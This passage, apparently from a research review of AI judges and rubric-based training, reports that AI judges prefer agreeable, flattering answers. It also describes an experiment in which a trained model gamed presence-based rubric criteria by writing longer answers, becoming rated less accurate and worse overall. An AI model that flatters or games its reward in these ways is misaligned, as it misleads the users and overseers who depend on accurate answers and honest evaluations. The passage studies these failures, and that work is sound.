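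AI judges also have habits, such as the preference for agreeable answers that Bharadwaj and colleagues measured. Gemma's comparisons under Anthropic's constitution suggest that a principle against flattery may not be enough to prevent this. A correction that works on human data may also not work on AI data. Lamparth and colleagues warn that length may correlate with sycophancy differently in the two, so the same correction could have different side effects.

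Rubrics can bring back the preference for length even when nobody asks for long answers and no human rater's taste is involved. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues in which criteria that reward the presence of something, such as mentioning a side effect, carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight. Longer answers satisfied more of these criteria. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that a stronger panel of judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. Judges who did not see the rubrics rated the trained policy as more complete than the original model, but less accurate, less concise, less relevant and worse overall. The experiment used a single training run and a weak AI judge, and a stronger judge might have delayed the effect.
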